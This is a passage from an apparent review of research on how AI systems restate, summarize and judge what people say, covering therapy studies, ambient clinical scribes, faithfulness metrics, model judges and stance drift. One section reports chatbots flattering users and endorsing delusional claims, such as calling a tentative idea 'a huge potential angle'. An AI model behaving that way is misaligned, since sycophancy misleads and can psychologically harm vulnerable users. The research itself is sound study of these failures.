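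To compare models with clinicians, Baldo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra read transcripts of real therapy sessions up to a given point and write the therapist's next turn. They also had the models run whole sessions with 40 invented patients, played by another model. A model judge then labelled the moves in each turn. The table gives the share of turns containing each move, averaged over the three models. A turn can contain more than one move.

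| Move | Human clinicians | Models continuing clinicians' sessions | Models running their own sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
| Interpretation | 3.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Questions to explore or clarify | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |

In the previous study, by contrast, models paraphrased almost every time and hardly ever asked questions. Much of the difference probably comes from the instructions, since how often a chatbot restates what users say depends heavily on how its developers have told it to write. Baldo and colleagues told the models to write at most two sentences and do only one thing per turn, either ask a question, reflect or propose a focus. A model that asked a question therefore had little room to restate anything. The clinicians had no such limit, and because they were talking aloud, their score for shared understanding includes turns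 such as "okay" and "mm-hm".

When the models ran their own sessions, about one turn in seven offered an interpretation, meaning a hypothesis that the patient hadn't voiced. This was roughly four times the clinicians' rate. When the models continued a clinician's session, they interpreted less than the clinician did. Perhaps models imitate a clinician's restraint when it is in the transcript and interpret more without it, but the patients in the sessions the models ran alone were simulated and the conversations were different, and Baldo and colleagues consider the cause unsettled. The interpretation label is also not very reliable. When five licensed psychologists labelled part of the material, their agreement on interpretation was only 0.45, compared with 0.65 for shared understanding, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

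The instructions also required the models to paraphrase the patient's words and never put them in quotation marks, presumably to stop the models from parroting, which would annoy most people. But a rule like this pushes a chatbot towards replacing "embarrassed" with another word, and we can't tell from the study how often the models would have quoted patients without it.

### Restatement in delusional conversations

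Keeping close to what someone said isn't always good for them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as the belief that the user had invented faster-than-light travel or that the chatbot was conscious. A language model labelled the messages using 28 codes, and it marked 36.3% of the chatbots' messages as restating the user's messages to demonstrate understanding.

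The code leaves out several kinds of restatement:

- summaries that the user had asked for
- interpretations that add new content or go well beyond the original
- repetitions of a single word or short phrase
- the chatbot's summaries of its own earlier messages
- text the chatbot drafted for the user to send to someone else

The codebook therefore leaves "It sounds like an incredibly painful and unfair experience" out of the count, treating it as an extrapolation that validates the user. So 36.3% is an estimate for restatements that stay fairly close to the user's words, and it excludes more inventive ones. The true figure for close restatements could be a good deal lower, though, because the labelling model tended to apply codes too often. In a test sample covering all 28 codes, most of the human annotators agreed with only 61% of the labels it had applied.

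The excluded cases may matter most. Moore and colleagues noticed that chatbots commonly rephrased and extended something the user had said, then told the user that they were unusual and the idea was important. In one exchange, the user mentioned an earlier discussion of whether an AI's inability to feel stillness could be a bar to sentience. The user put this tentatively, using "could" twice, but the chatbot called it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

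Even a restatement allowed under the code can endorse the user's claims. After one user described a magnetic energy system, the chatbot replied that the user had "essentially outlined a system" that stores magnetic energy in a stable plasma arc. The reply may have reproduced the user's claims accurately, but saying that the user "outlined a system" that stores energy assumes that a working design exists. A doctor making a note of the same conversation would write that the patient reports having designed such a system, which records the same claims without endorsing them.

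Moore and colleagues classify reflective summaries as a form of sycophancy, alongside praise and flattery. That seems too broad, since counsellors use the same technique deliberately and it is common in the supportive replies on Reddit. The study also had no comparison group of users who came to no harm, so it is unclear whether the summaries helped to sustain the delusions or the chatbot summarized what everyone said that way. Of the chats where the model was known, 81% were with GPT-4o, an older model.

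### From consultation to clinical note

A restatement that goes into a patient's medical record is harder to dispute than one in a chat. An ambient scribe is software that drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation. The clinician is supposed to check and correct the draft before signing it.

In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) asked eight psychiatrists in Dubai what they thought of an AI scribe they had just used for the first time, in consultations with people trained to play patients. One psychiatrist explained that they would never ask a patient about "auditory hallucinations", and had instead asked, "could you hear any voices". The scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist called this a very good interpretation of the psychiatric terms.

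Psychiatrists want to talk to patients in ordinary language, but colleagues who read the file expect professional vocabulary, and the scribe lets them use both. In a clinical note, "denied" conventionally means only that the patient said no. A psychiatrist writing the note without a scribe might well have used the same wording, so any objection to it is partly an objection to how doctors write.

Still, the translation changes the meaning in two ways. Voices are only one kind of auditory hallucination, so a patient who hears music or footsteps could truthfully answer no to the psychiatrist's question, and the note would turn that answer into a denial of the whole category. The patient also has to decide what counts as a voice. Someone who believes that a dead relative speaks to them might say no because they don't think of it as "hearing voices". A later doctor who saw the original question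 could guess at this and ask again, but one who saw only the note would have no reason to. "Asked whether they could hear any voices; said no" is slightly longer and avoids both problems.

Changing "hears voices" to "auditory hallucinations" would be riskier if the patient had answered yes. Someone who hears voices could be hearing noisy neighbours through thin walls, but "auditory hallucinations" means the voices weren't real. Deciding which it is is the psychiatrist's job, and the scribe would have done it in what looks like a simple change of wording. The patient couldn't object, because the term first appears in a document written after they have answered.

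Bokhari and colleagues also warn that the phrase may imply that the clinician explicitly assessed the patient for the symptom, when the clinician may have asked in some other form or not at all. In this case the psychiatrist did ask about voices, so only the wording is wrong. If nobody had asked, the same phrase would be made up, and a reader of the note could not tell the two cases apart.

The scribe did handle some gaps well. When a psychiatrist skipped part of the assessment, such as the patient's forensic history, the note marked it as not done, which is more useful than not mentioning it and much better than a plausible guess. The psychiatrists also approved of the scribe leaving out jokes and words of comfort. But one of them mentioned consoling a patient who had started crying. A note can omit the comforting words in that case, but it should record the crying, which may be important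 evidence about the patient's condition.

Another psychiatrist had seen a note that described a patient's affect (the emotion they showed outwardly) as "euphoric" when it wasn't. Clinicians judge affect partly by a patient's face and manner, which a microphone can't pick up, so a scribe that records affect has to infer it from the conversation. These examples don't show how common such errors are, because Bokhari and colleagues report what the psychiatrists remembered and didn't systematically compare the notes with the recordings.

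### Wrong speaker, lost "no", too much certainty

Scribes can also make errors that no clinician would defend as translation. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, explains these errors by following the data through the software. A microphone captures the sound, a speech recognition system transcribes it, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so the model that writes the note never has access to the conversation.

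Speaker attribution errors begin in the transcript. The software has to work out which stretches of speech belong to the same person, and then which person is the doctor. If it gets this wrong, the note can be false even when every word was transcribed correctly. The note can record a doctor's question about chest pain as the patient's complaint, or a mother's stroke as the patient's own. Such errors are hard to spot because the resulting sentence looks normal in a medical note.

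In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) played recordings of four simulated primary care appointments to six commercial scribes, adding background noise, interruptions and extra voices in some tests. The team rated all six scribes' notes good to excellent, but no scribe was consistently free of errors. Extra speakers and unrelated conversation made both transcripts and notes less accurate. But some scribes wrote excellent notes from slightly faulty transcripts, and others did the reverse.

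Reversed negation means that the note records a symptom the patient denied as present. For example, "denied auditory hallucinations" reverses its meaning if the first word is dropped. Kuhn places this error in the note-writing stage, where the language model filters and condenses the transcript. He also lists a tendency to complete familiar clinical patterns too confidently, which suggests one way the error could happen. If a patient has most of the symptoms of a common illness, a model that predicts likely text may add the missing one. The note may also keep the dose or date a patient first gave, even after the patient corrected it.

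Clinical scribes make a mistake similar to CRBot's with "maybe" when they overstate a patient's certainty. For example, a patient says the pain might have started after some gardening, and the note gives gardening as the cause. This changes the strength of the claim, and someone reading the medical record may also mistake the patient's guess for the doctor's conclusion.

How often does all this happen? Kuhn collects results from several evaluations, most of them with simulated patients:

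- Biro and colleagues (2025) checked 44 draft notes from two products. Seventy percent contained at least one error, and the average was 2.9 errors per note.
- Anderson and colleagues (2025) ran 14 simulated appointments through five products. On average, the products left out or got wrong 26.3% of the key clinical details, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors.
- Brunner and colleagues (2026) scored the notes of two products for quality, and gave them averages of 38.3 and 33.1 out of 50.

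Kuhn gives no separate rates for wrong speakers, reversed negations or overstated certainty, but the second study allows a rough upper limit. If about three quarters of the errors were omissions, the products got something like 6% of the key details wrong and left out about 20%. The three kinds of error in this section would mostly fall within that 6%. Each case may do more harm than an omission, since a false symptom can lead to the wrong treatment, but a clinician who checks a draft only for false statements will miss most of its errors.

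Anderson and colleagues also found that only 19.5% of transcript errors reached the notes. The language model either corrected the rest from context or left those passages out. Correcting errors helps, but it relies on the same guessing from context that can insert a symptom nobody mentioned.

In a blinded comparison of 97 patient visits, also covered in Kuhn's review, the AI scribes' notes were more thorough and better organized than the specialists' own, but also wordier and more likely to contain invented material.

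The errors are also more common for some patients than for others. Kuhn cites a study of home health visits in which speech recognition made more mistakes with Black patients than with White patients. Even a scribe that transcribes two patients equally well could still describe them differently. To test whether a patient's gender affects a summary, for example, researchers can give a model the same care record twice, changing only the name and pronouns, and compare what the summaries emphasize and leave out.

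## Labelling and scoring departures from what was said

Comparing a restatement with its source gives useful evidence only if a second person could repeat the comparison and get roughly the same answer. The usual method is to check one claim at a time. *CHI* (2026) traces the approach to FActScore, a 2023 metric that splits model-written biographies into single facts and checks each one against Wikipedia. For a restatement, the checker compares each claim with the user's words instead.

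### Checking claim by claim

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the restatement into single claims, each of which could be right or wrong on its own.
2. For each claim, copy out the source words that bear on it, or write "none".
3. Compare the claim with those words and give it a support level, from 5 (stated) to 1 (unsupported).
4. Go back through the source, list the points it makes, and mark which ones the restatement keeps.

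Splitting a sentence into separate claims matters because a compound claim can pass when only part of it is right. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error in models that check claims. "You're hurt that your sister forgot your birthday" makes two claims, and a checker who treats it as one may find the forgotten birthday in the source and accept the whole sentence, even if the user never mentioned being hurt. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for a good split: each claim makes only one checkable assertion, and the claims together cover the sentence, keep everyone and everything it names, and don't repeat each other.

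Splitting is itself a kind of restatement, so it can introduce errors, though these seem to be uncommon. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had split off and found one factual error, plus 13 claims that made no sense out of context. *VetScore* (2026) reports problems in 11 of 120 segments of veterinary answers, five of which slightly changed the meaning. But those texts consist mostly of plain facts, and a worried message contains more hedges that splitting could drop. If the list of source points records "a bit embarrassed" as "embarrassed", the restatement will be compared with something the user didn't say.

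Copying out the source words also takes care. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim into smaller ones helped when each smaller claim had its own matching evidence and the verdicts on them were reliable. Otherwise, splitting could make no difference or make the final verdicts worse.

The table applies the first three steps to two of the restatements from the birthday example.

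| Restatement | Claim | Source words | Support level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed | Your sister forgot your birthday | "My sister forgot my birthday" | 5, stated |
| Condensed | You're embarrassed about it | "I'm a bit embarrassed about it" | 4, paraphrased |
| Condensed | You want to know whether to bring it up before Sunday | "Should I mention it before the family lunch on Sunday" | 4, paraphrased |
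| Hurt and reconciliation | Your sister forgot your birthday | "My sister forgot my birthday" | 5, stated |
| Hurt and reconciliation | You're hurt about it | "I'm a bit embarrassed about it" | 2, weakly supported |
| Hurt and reconciliation | You'd like to make things right between you | None | 1, unsupported |

Two scores follow from this. Precision measures how much of the restatement has support, and coverage measures how much of the source survives:

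precision = claims at level 4 or 5 ÷ all claims in the restatement

coverage = source points kept ÷ all points in the source

The message makes about eight points: the sister forgot the birthday, it was last week, the user is embarrassed, the embarrassment is slight, the user isn't angry, the user wonders whether to mention it, the deadline is Sunday's lunch, and leaving it is an option. The condensed version has a precision of 3/3 (100%). It keeps the forgotten birthday, the embarrassment, the question and the deadline, so its coverage is 4/8 (50%). The hurt version has a precision of 1/3 (33%) and a coverage of 1/8 (13%).

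These figures are less exact than they look. A checker who counts the rift implied by "make things right" as a separate claim gets a precision of 1/4 for the hurt version. Counting level 3 as support would mean accepting the interpreted version's worry about an awkward lunch. The coverage score gives "last week" the same weight as "I'm not angry with her", though the second matters more, so it helps to mark the important points in the source before reading the restatement. Both scores measure only departures from the source, so the near-verbatim version gets 100% on each although it shows no sign of understanding.

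The condensed version also keeps its perfect precision after dropping "a bit", because "embarrassed" is otherwise a fair paraphrase, so changes of strength need their own scores. *CHI* similarly criticises single scores in general, because a summary with three wrong names can get the same score as one with three wrong numbers, although the errors need different fixes. A list of the errors by type should therefore accompany the two scores.

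### Errors that conversations invite

Most lists of error types come from research on news summaries. Conversations add further problems because a summary has to turn several people's "I" and "you" into a single third-person account. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors into ten categories and illustrates them with a chat in which a user asks for a steak and mushroom recipe, the assistant finds one that comes with roasted beets and potato salad, and the user says it sounds yummy.

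| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | The summary swaps the last two turns |
| Missed turn | It leaves out the assistant's last question |
| Speaker misattribution | It has the assistant call the recipe yummy |
| Speaker identity bias | It calls the user "she" |
| Viewpoint distortion | It states as fact that the assistant began looking up a recipe |
| Wrong linking | It turns the side dishes into roasted potato and beet salad |
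| Changed meaning | It replaces "mushroom" with "tofu" |
| Extrinsic conversation | It adds that the user wanted a side of greens |
| Extrinsic context | It adds that the user was probably hungry |
| Missed conversation | It mentions the beets but not the potato salad |

Beyond cases like the tofu example, changed meaning includes exaggeration, misread idioms and questions turned into statements. Summarizing "Should I mention it?" as "The user plans to mention it" would count, as would dropping "a bit" from what the user said.

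Viewpoint distortion means presenting a speaker's claim as fact. For example, if an assistant said that it was looking up a recipe, a summary distorts this by stating that it was looking one up, because the summarizer can't know whether it did. Keeping "said that" avoids the error, just as a doctor writes that a patient reports having designed an energy system. Ramnath and colleagues consider the error harmless when little is at stake but serious in, for example, a record of what a customer told a bank. They therefore don't count it as a hallucination, which they define as content that the source doesn't support.

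An inferred motive, such as the user's probable hunger, counts as extrinsic context, as does most of what this reference calls inferred intent.

Ramnath and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B summarize 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, from a dataset published in 2022. Of the summaries, 70.3% contained at least one hallucination, 20.8% contained a viewpoint distortion, and 29.7% missed a whole turn. The figure for missed conversation, 73.4%, means little because leaving out any detail counted. Viewpoint distortions tended to come at the start of a summary, often because users begin by explaining why they are asking and the summary repeats the explanation as fact. Invented content and added explanations came mostly at the end, where the summarizer often finished with a comment on what a speaker had meant. The conversations were short and a single model wrote all the summaries,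 so the rates don't carry over to today's assistants.

Two annotators looked for each error in each summary, and the researchers settled disagreements. The researchers don't report how often the two annotators agreed, which makes the results for model judges harder to interpret. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of summaries with the error that the judge flags and the share without it that the judge clears, so guessing gives 50%.

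| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed turn | 82.9% | 60.3% |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0% | 56.8% |
| Extrinsic context | 72.9% | 73.2% |
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% |

Both judges detected added explanations fairly well, but they did little better than guessing on changed meaning. Two smaller open models did no better. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models accept more rewording than the annotators did. That is likely, but the annotators may also have disagreed with each other about what counts as a change of meaning, and if so, no judge could have matched them closely. The two models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. For now, anyone who relies on a model judge should check a sample by hand for altered words.

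### From shared words to entailment

Researchers developed automatic scores long before they used language models as judges. The older scores are now mostly of historical interest, but software still reports them, and each misses a particular kind of error.

The simplest score is word overlap. ROUGE, from 2004, measures how many words or short word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. An assistant's restatement has no such reference, but a checker can compare it with the source instead. If the source is "I'm not angry with her", every word of the restatement "I'm angry with her" appears in it, so the restatement's word precision is 100%, although it reverses the meaning. The faithful "I'm not cross with my sister" shares only three of its six words with the source and gets 50%. A stronger verb, such as "confront" for "mention", lowers the score as much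 as a harmless synonym would. An invented motive lowers it only because it uses new words.

*Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) makes the same two criticisms of word-based scores: they miss paraphrases and don't properly penalize changes in meaning when the words stay the same. ROUGE also agrees less well with human judgments when language models wrote the summaries, according to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026). ROUGE is still a quick way to find copied text.

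Embedding similarity was meant to fix the problem with paraphrases. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with related content get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *a* and *b*:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A cosine of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. BERTScore, another common metric, compares individual words in context in a similar way. Both metrics give "cross with my sister" and "angry with her" a high similarity score. But they mostly measure whether two texts are about the same thing, so a sentence and its opposite can also score high.

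*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tests whether embedding models place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. People rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as nearly identical, at 0.96 out of 1, but eight of nine models placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. In a larger test with close paraphrases, the models made this mistake in about 23% of cases.

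Embeddings are also poor at capturing how strongly a claim is stated. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "funding may be available" to "may very well be available" inside a long sentence gives a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gives 0.98. So a high score is not evidence that a restatement has kept a "not" or a "maybe". A restatement that adds a plausible motive would probably score high too, since hurt feelings, for example, are closely related to a forgotten birthday.

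Entailment models are much closer to what a checker needs. Such a model takes a source and a claim, and estimates the probability that the source entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. *Faithful by Design* (2026) turns these probabilities into a score. The study had three models write 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, then tested each summary sentence as a claim against the trial record. The score was the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5.

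In principle this catches all three kinds of change. A dropped "not" should be labelled a contradiction, and an invented motive should be labelled neither entailed nor contradicted. "You want to know whether to confront her" may be missed, because although mentioning something doesn't entail confronting anyone, the sentences are so alike that the probability of entailment may still exceed 0.5. A ten-sentence summary with one invented diagnosis gets 0.9, even though the error is serious. And because the model checks only sentences in the summary, a summary that leaves out nearly everything can get a perfect score.

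Long sources are harder to score because many of these models can't process a whole document at once. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used a common workaround. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar source sentences together with their neighbors, scored the summary sentence against each passage, and kept the highest score. They then averaged these scores over the summary. Because retrieval relies on embedding similarity, it can find a passage on the right topic but miss the sentence where the speaker took the statement back.

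Mujahid and colleagues then rewrote the summaries in seven ways that should not change the facts, such as using synonyms or simpler sentences, and tested six metrics. A sound metric would give the same score before and after. All six changed their scores to some degree, and they had particular trouble with rewrites that used a negation to say the same thing ("she didn't leave" for "she stayed"). MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims, was more stable than most but also had trouble with those negations, especially in legal texts. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites, and the researchers checked them with an entailment model. A few may still have changed the meaning, but that is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

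Metrics based on question answering check a summary indirectly. QAGS, from 2020, uses a model to write questions about the summary, answers them from both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. This works well for names, dates and amounts. If the summary says the lunch is on Saturday but the source gives a different day, the question "When is the lunch?" gets two different answers.

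The method can find only the changes its questions ask about. Questions written from the restatement will never reveal that it left out the user's "I'm not angry with her", though questions written from the source could. Questions written from the restatement may also repeat its errors. If it says "I'm angry with her", a model might write "Who is the user angry with?", and an answering model that overlooks the "not" in the source could answer "her" from both texts, so the answers would match. "Why does the user want to talk to their sister?" should expose an invented wish for reconciliation, but only if the answering model reports that the source gives no reason. Whether "mention" and "confront" count as the same answer depends on how the software compares them.

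### Model judges and the benchmarks in 2026

A model judge reads the source and the restatement together and returns a verdict according to written instructions. It can allow for paraphrase, detect a dropped "not" and explain its decision. The same model can also separate the claims and find the source words for each. A model judge is the most useful automatic method, but the results for changed meaning show that it often fails to flag altered words.

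The main public test of such checkers is LLM-AggreFact, whose test set has 29,320 claims from 11 collections that people labelled. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a system that puts questions about each claim to as many as three models and accepts a contradiction only if two of them agree. In November 2026 its average balanced accuracy was 79.51%, indistinguishable from the 79.45% of the best system on the public leaderboard. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists slightly lower scores for much older models, with 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 75.9% for GPT-4o.

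A gain of two or three points is small given how much models have improved at nearly everything else. On the benchmark's meeting summaries there was no gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84.6%, compared with 80.4% for GauntletScore and 83.7% for the best of the six leading systems. Hobbs and Hinson also tested a current general-purpose model on about a tenth of the claims, and it scored 79.6%, no better than the specialized systems. Most likely, errors and disagreements in the human labels now hold the scores down, and later studies of those labels support this explanation.

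The benchmark averages also don't show what kind of mistakes a checker makes. Two of the models in GauntletScore accepted about 89% of the supported claims but caught only about 67% of the unsupported ones. The general-purpose model was stricter and reached a similar score with different errors. The stricter model would probably be better for checking memory entries, but might not be if staff have to review every flag.

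Other rankings measure how often models add unsupported content when they summarize. Vectara, which sells search and question-answering software, runs the best-known one and redesigned it to be harder for leading models. According to Hobbs and Hinson, hallucination rates on October 22, 2026 ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% across the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate than any of them, at 5.6%. These rates don't establish that models have become less faithful, because automatic detection makes errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes Vectara's own work, acknowledges that both trained detectors and model judges still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. The ranking does show that switching to the newest model doesn't reliably fix unfaithful summaries.

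Judges are more useful if they state their confidence, since people can then review the doubtful cases. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, told judges that they had been overconfident in the past and had them argue for both "true" and "false" before deciding. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 8.9 to 3.8 percentage points. The same instructions made verdicts noticeably less accurate in models from before 2025, but only slightly less accurate in newer ones. Advice on instructing judges can therefore go out of date within a model generation or two.

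Judges still have trouble assessing omissions. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested whether judges could tell how much was missing from chains of reasoning after researchers had deleted steps. Even the best judges tracked the gaps only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.33. The test used chains of reasoning rather than conversations, but the result is a good reason to give a judge a list of source points and have it mark whether each one appears in the summary, instead of asking it whether the summary is complete.

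### The judge's instructions set the standard

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that how strict or lenient a judge is usually depends far more on its instructions than on which model is judging. In the main test, three Claude models of different sizes graded security reports, some correct and some with planted flaws. The judges passed 96% to 100% of the correct reports when they used a checklist written by a person, but only 0% to 4% when they used one written by a model, mostly because the model's checklist required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on how to fix the problem. All the judges were Claude models, so judges from different companies may vary more.

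The researchers found the same problem, on a smaller scale, with summaries of conversations. In one conversation, Ann tells Mike to buy butter. Human annotators accepted a summary that said "acquire butter" as consistent and rejected one in which Ann asks for ghee. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a checklist of ten yes/no questions for judging summaries, and a summary passed only if every answer was yes. The researchers then showed the model 46 summaries with the annotators' verdicts and had it revise the checklist to match them. The annotators were more lenient than the original checklist, so the new version accepted any claim that was "a reasonable reading" of the conversation.

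They tested this version on 100 other summaries. It passed 40 of the 51 that annotators considered consistent (78.4%) and flagged 40 of the 49 they considered inconsistent.

Next, the researchers had the model review its checklist for gaps and ambiguities, without any further human verdicts. The model changed "a reasonable reading" to "clearly implied". Under the old wording, a concluding interpretation, such as a remark on what a set of ratings suggests, passed if it followed plausibly from the conversation, but now it had to follow from what the participants had said. The model also stopped allowing loose phrasing and reports of only one side of someone's mixed views, and it added three checks, bringing the total from 11 to 14.

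After this single round, the judge passed only 28 of the 51 consistent summaries, or 54.9%. The researchers tested the revision as a whole, so the effect of "clearly implied" can't be separated from that of the other changes. After a second round, the judge passed 30 of the 51 and caught 42 of the 49 inconsistent summaries. Overall, it caught two more inconsistent summaries than at the start, but wrongly failed ten more consistent ones.

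The stricter checklist may be right for some uses. In the birthday example, the worry about an awkward lunch is a reasonable reading of the message, but the message doesn't clearly imply it. A company might accept that guess in a chat reply, where the user can object, and reject it in a memory entry. It is a mistake to let a model make that choice while it appears to be tidying up the wording.

Checklists also get stricter as they get longer. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good summaries, and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good summaries pass all ten. On a second set of texts, which included answers to questions, a ten-item checklist passed 41% of the responses that annotators considered faithful. When the judge read the same ten requirements as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, it passed 75% of them. One answer the checklist rejected explained that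 Oracle had two chief executives because its founder had stepped down and two people had replaced him. The passages supported this, but the checklist penalized the small inference needed to connect them.

Asgari and colleagues divide the blame for each wrongly failed text equally among the checks that failed it. If three checks reject a good summary, each gets a third of the blame. They divide the credit for catching a bad text in the same way, and also count how often a check was the only one to catch something. In the security task, the models deleted 186 checks during self-review. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had ever helped to fail a correct report. The researchers therefore recommend that checks based on people's verdicts be protected from automatic revision. They would let a model delete or merge other checks without supervision, but never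 add or tighten them.

### Checking a judge against people

The researchers could find these results only because they had human verdicts to compare with. Anyone who uses a judge also needs human verdicts on their own kind of text, because a judge that works on news articles may fail on everyday conversations. However, human verdicts also have faults.

Most benchmarks have one verdict per summary and assume that a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators apply this rule. They had five models judge every sentence separately, then compared the human verdict on the whole summary with the average of the sentence verdicts and with the lowest one. If people followed the rule, their verdicts should track the lowest. The human verdicts tracked the average more closely for all five models on two of the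 four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two, which suggests that people pass summaries that are mostly right.

The researchers also looked at summaries that people had called faithful even though all five models flagged the same sentence. An annotator checked 78 such sentences and found 61 of them unfaithful. A judge that agrees closely with human verdicts on whole summaries may therefore miss the same errors, so it is safer to collect human verdicts on each claim.

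*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two older benchmarks. Two adjudicators settled the cases where GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original label didn't all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on one benchmark and 87% on the other. When GPT-5 Mini disagreed with both Gemini and the label, they sided with it only 8% and 30% of the time. This suggests that many labels are wrong, but the adjudicators were two of the researchers. They could also read the models' explanations before deciding, and those explanations may have swayed them. Adjudicators should first decide without seeing them.

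The comparison should separately report how many faithful claims the judge passes and how many departures it catches. In *C2-Faith*, DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 94.7% of the corrupted reasoning chains and o4-mini flagged 92.0%, but DeepSeek-V3.1 also flagged 29.6% of the intact ones, compared with 10.4% for o4-mini. Overall accuracy can mislead even more. One of the security checklists marked nearly every report as flawed, good or bad, and would have scored 89% on a test set in which nine out of ten reports had flaws. A test set for restatements should contain plenty of faithful ones, along with several examples each of a lost "not", a stronger verb and an invented motive.

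It is also useful to measure how well people agree with each other, because a judge can hardly be expected to do better. For SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries rated by experts, Hsiao reports that the experts' agreement was 0.80 out of 1 on whether a summary was faithful to its source, but only 0.40 on relevance, which includes whether it kept the important content. Coverage scores are therefore more open to dispute than precision scores. On faithfulness, the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that judges agreed much better with people after reading a few human-annotated summaries of the same source.

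The speaker is the obvious person to judge whether a restatement of what they said about themselves is accurate. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) checked what 29 models said about him, then tested whether model judges could find the false statements he had identified. The best judge did well, with an F1 score of 0.93, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of its flags that were correct. Biographical facts are an easy case, because people know where they studied but may be less certain whether they were hurt or only embarrassed.

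Speakers can also confuse what they said with what is true of them. The user with the forgotten birthday might read "you're hurt", realize it's true, and approve it even though their message didn't say so. Speakers should therefore answer two separate questions about each claim, with their original message in view: did you say or mean to convey this, and is it true? Only the first answer is relevant to faithfulness. To test coverage, speakers can underline the most important parts of their message before they see the restatement, so that its emphasis doesn't influence them.

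Counselling clients often say yes out of politeness, and users clicking through a list of claims may do so out of boredom. Including a few deliberately altered claims in the list would reveal this. If a user approves an altered claim, such as "You're angry with your sister", their other approvals are very weak evidence that those claims match what they said.

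## Measuring changes of stance, framing and emphasis

Suppose a user writes, "I suppose I'd vote for the bus lane, though I can see why the shopkeepers are worried." An assistant restates this as "You're in favor of the bus lane, although shopkeepers are worried about it." Both claims would pass a check against the user's message, but the restatement removes the user's hesitation and reports the shopkeepers' worry without the user's sympathy for it. Someone who reads only the restatement will expect the user to argue for the bus lane, which the user may not want to do.

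*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026) looked for this kind of change in news. Three small models retold about 1,900 articles as short stories, each from an assigned point of view such as a witness's. One article was about a man who persuaded his ex-partner to come to his home and then allegedly raped her. In the story, the two are talking when "it escalated into an alleged sexual assault". This doesn't contradict the article, but the subject of the sentence is now the conversation instead of the man.

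Of 1,445 stories that models wrote about disasters, crimes and attacks, 562 did not contradict their source. In 34% of those 562, at least one of two model judges found an unjustified change in who did what to whom, or in what caused what. Both judges found such a change in only 27 stories, about 5%, so the true rate is very uncertain. These changes were much rarer when the models that wrote the stories wrote plain summaries instead. Passing a factual check is therefore weaker evidence that a retelling is faithful when the model has more freedom.

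### Stance: from opinion to argument and back

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, measured what happens to an opinion when one person has a model write an argument for it and another person has a model work out what the writer thinks. The test has four steps:

1. Take a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and assign one of five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly.
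2. Have a model write an argument of at most 100 words for that stance, without naming the stance.
3. In a separate call, have the same model read the argument and choose which of the five stances it takes.
4. Repeat this 100 times for every stance and proposition, and record how often each assigned stance comes back as each of the five.

The results for a proposition form a five-by-five table called a transition matrix. Each row is an assigned stance, each column is an extracted stance, and the entry T_ij is the probability that stance i is extracted as stance j. If the process preserved every stance, the diagonal entries would all be 1 and the rest 0. The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal entries across 112 debate propositions. A model that picked stances at random would score 0.2.

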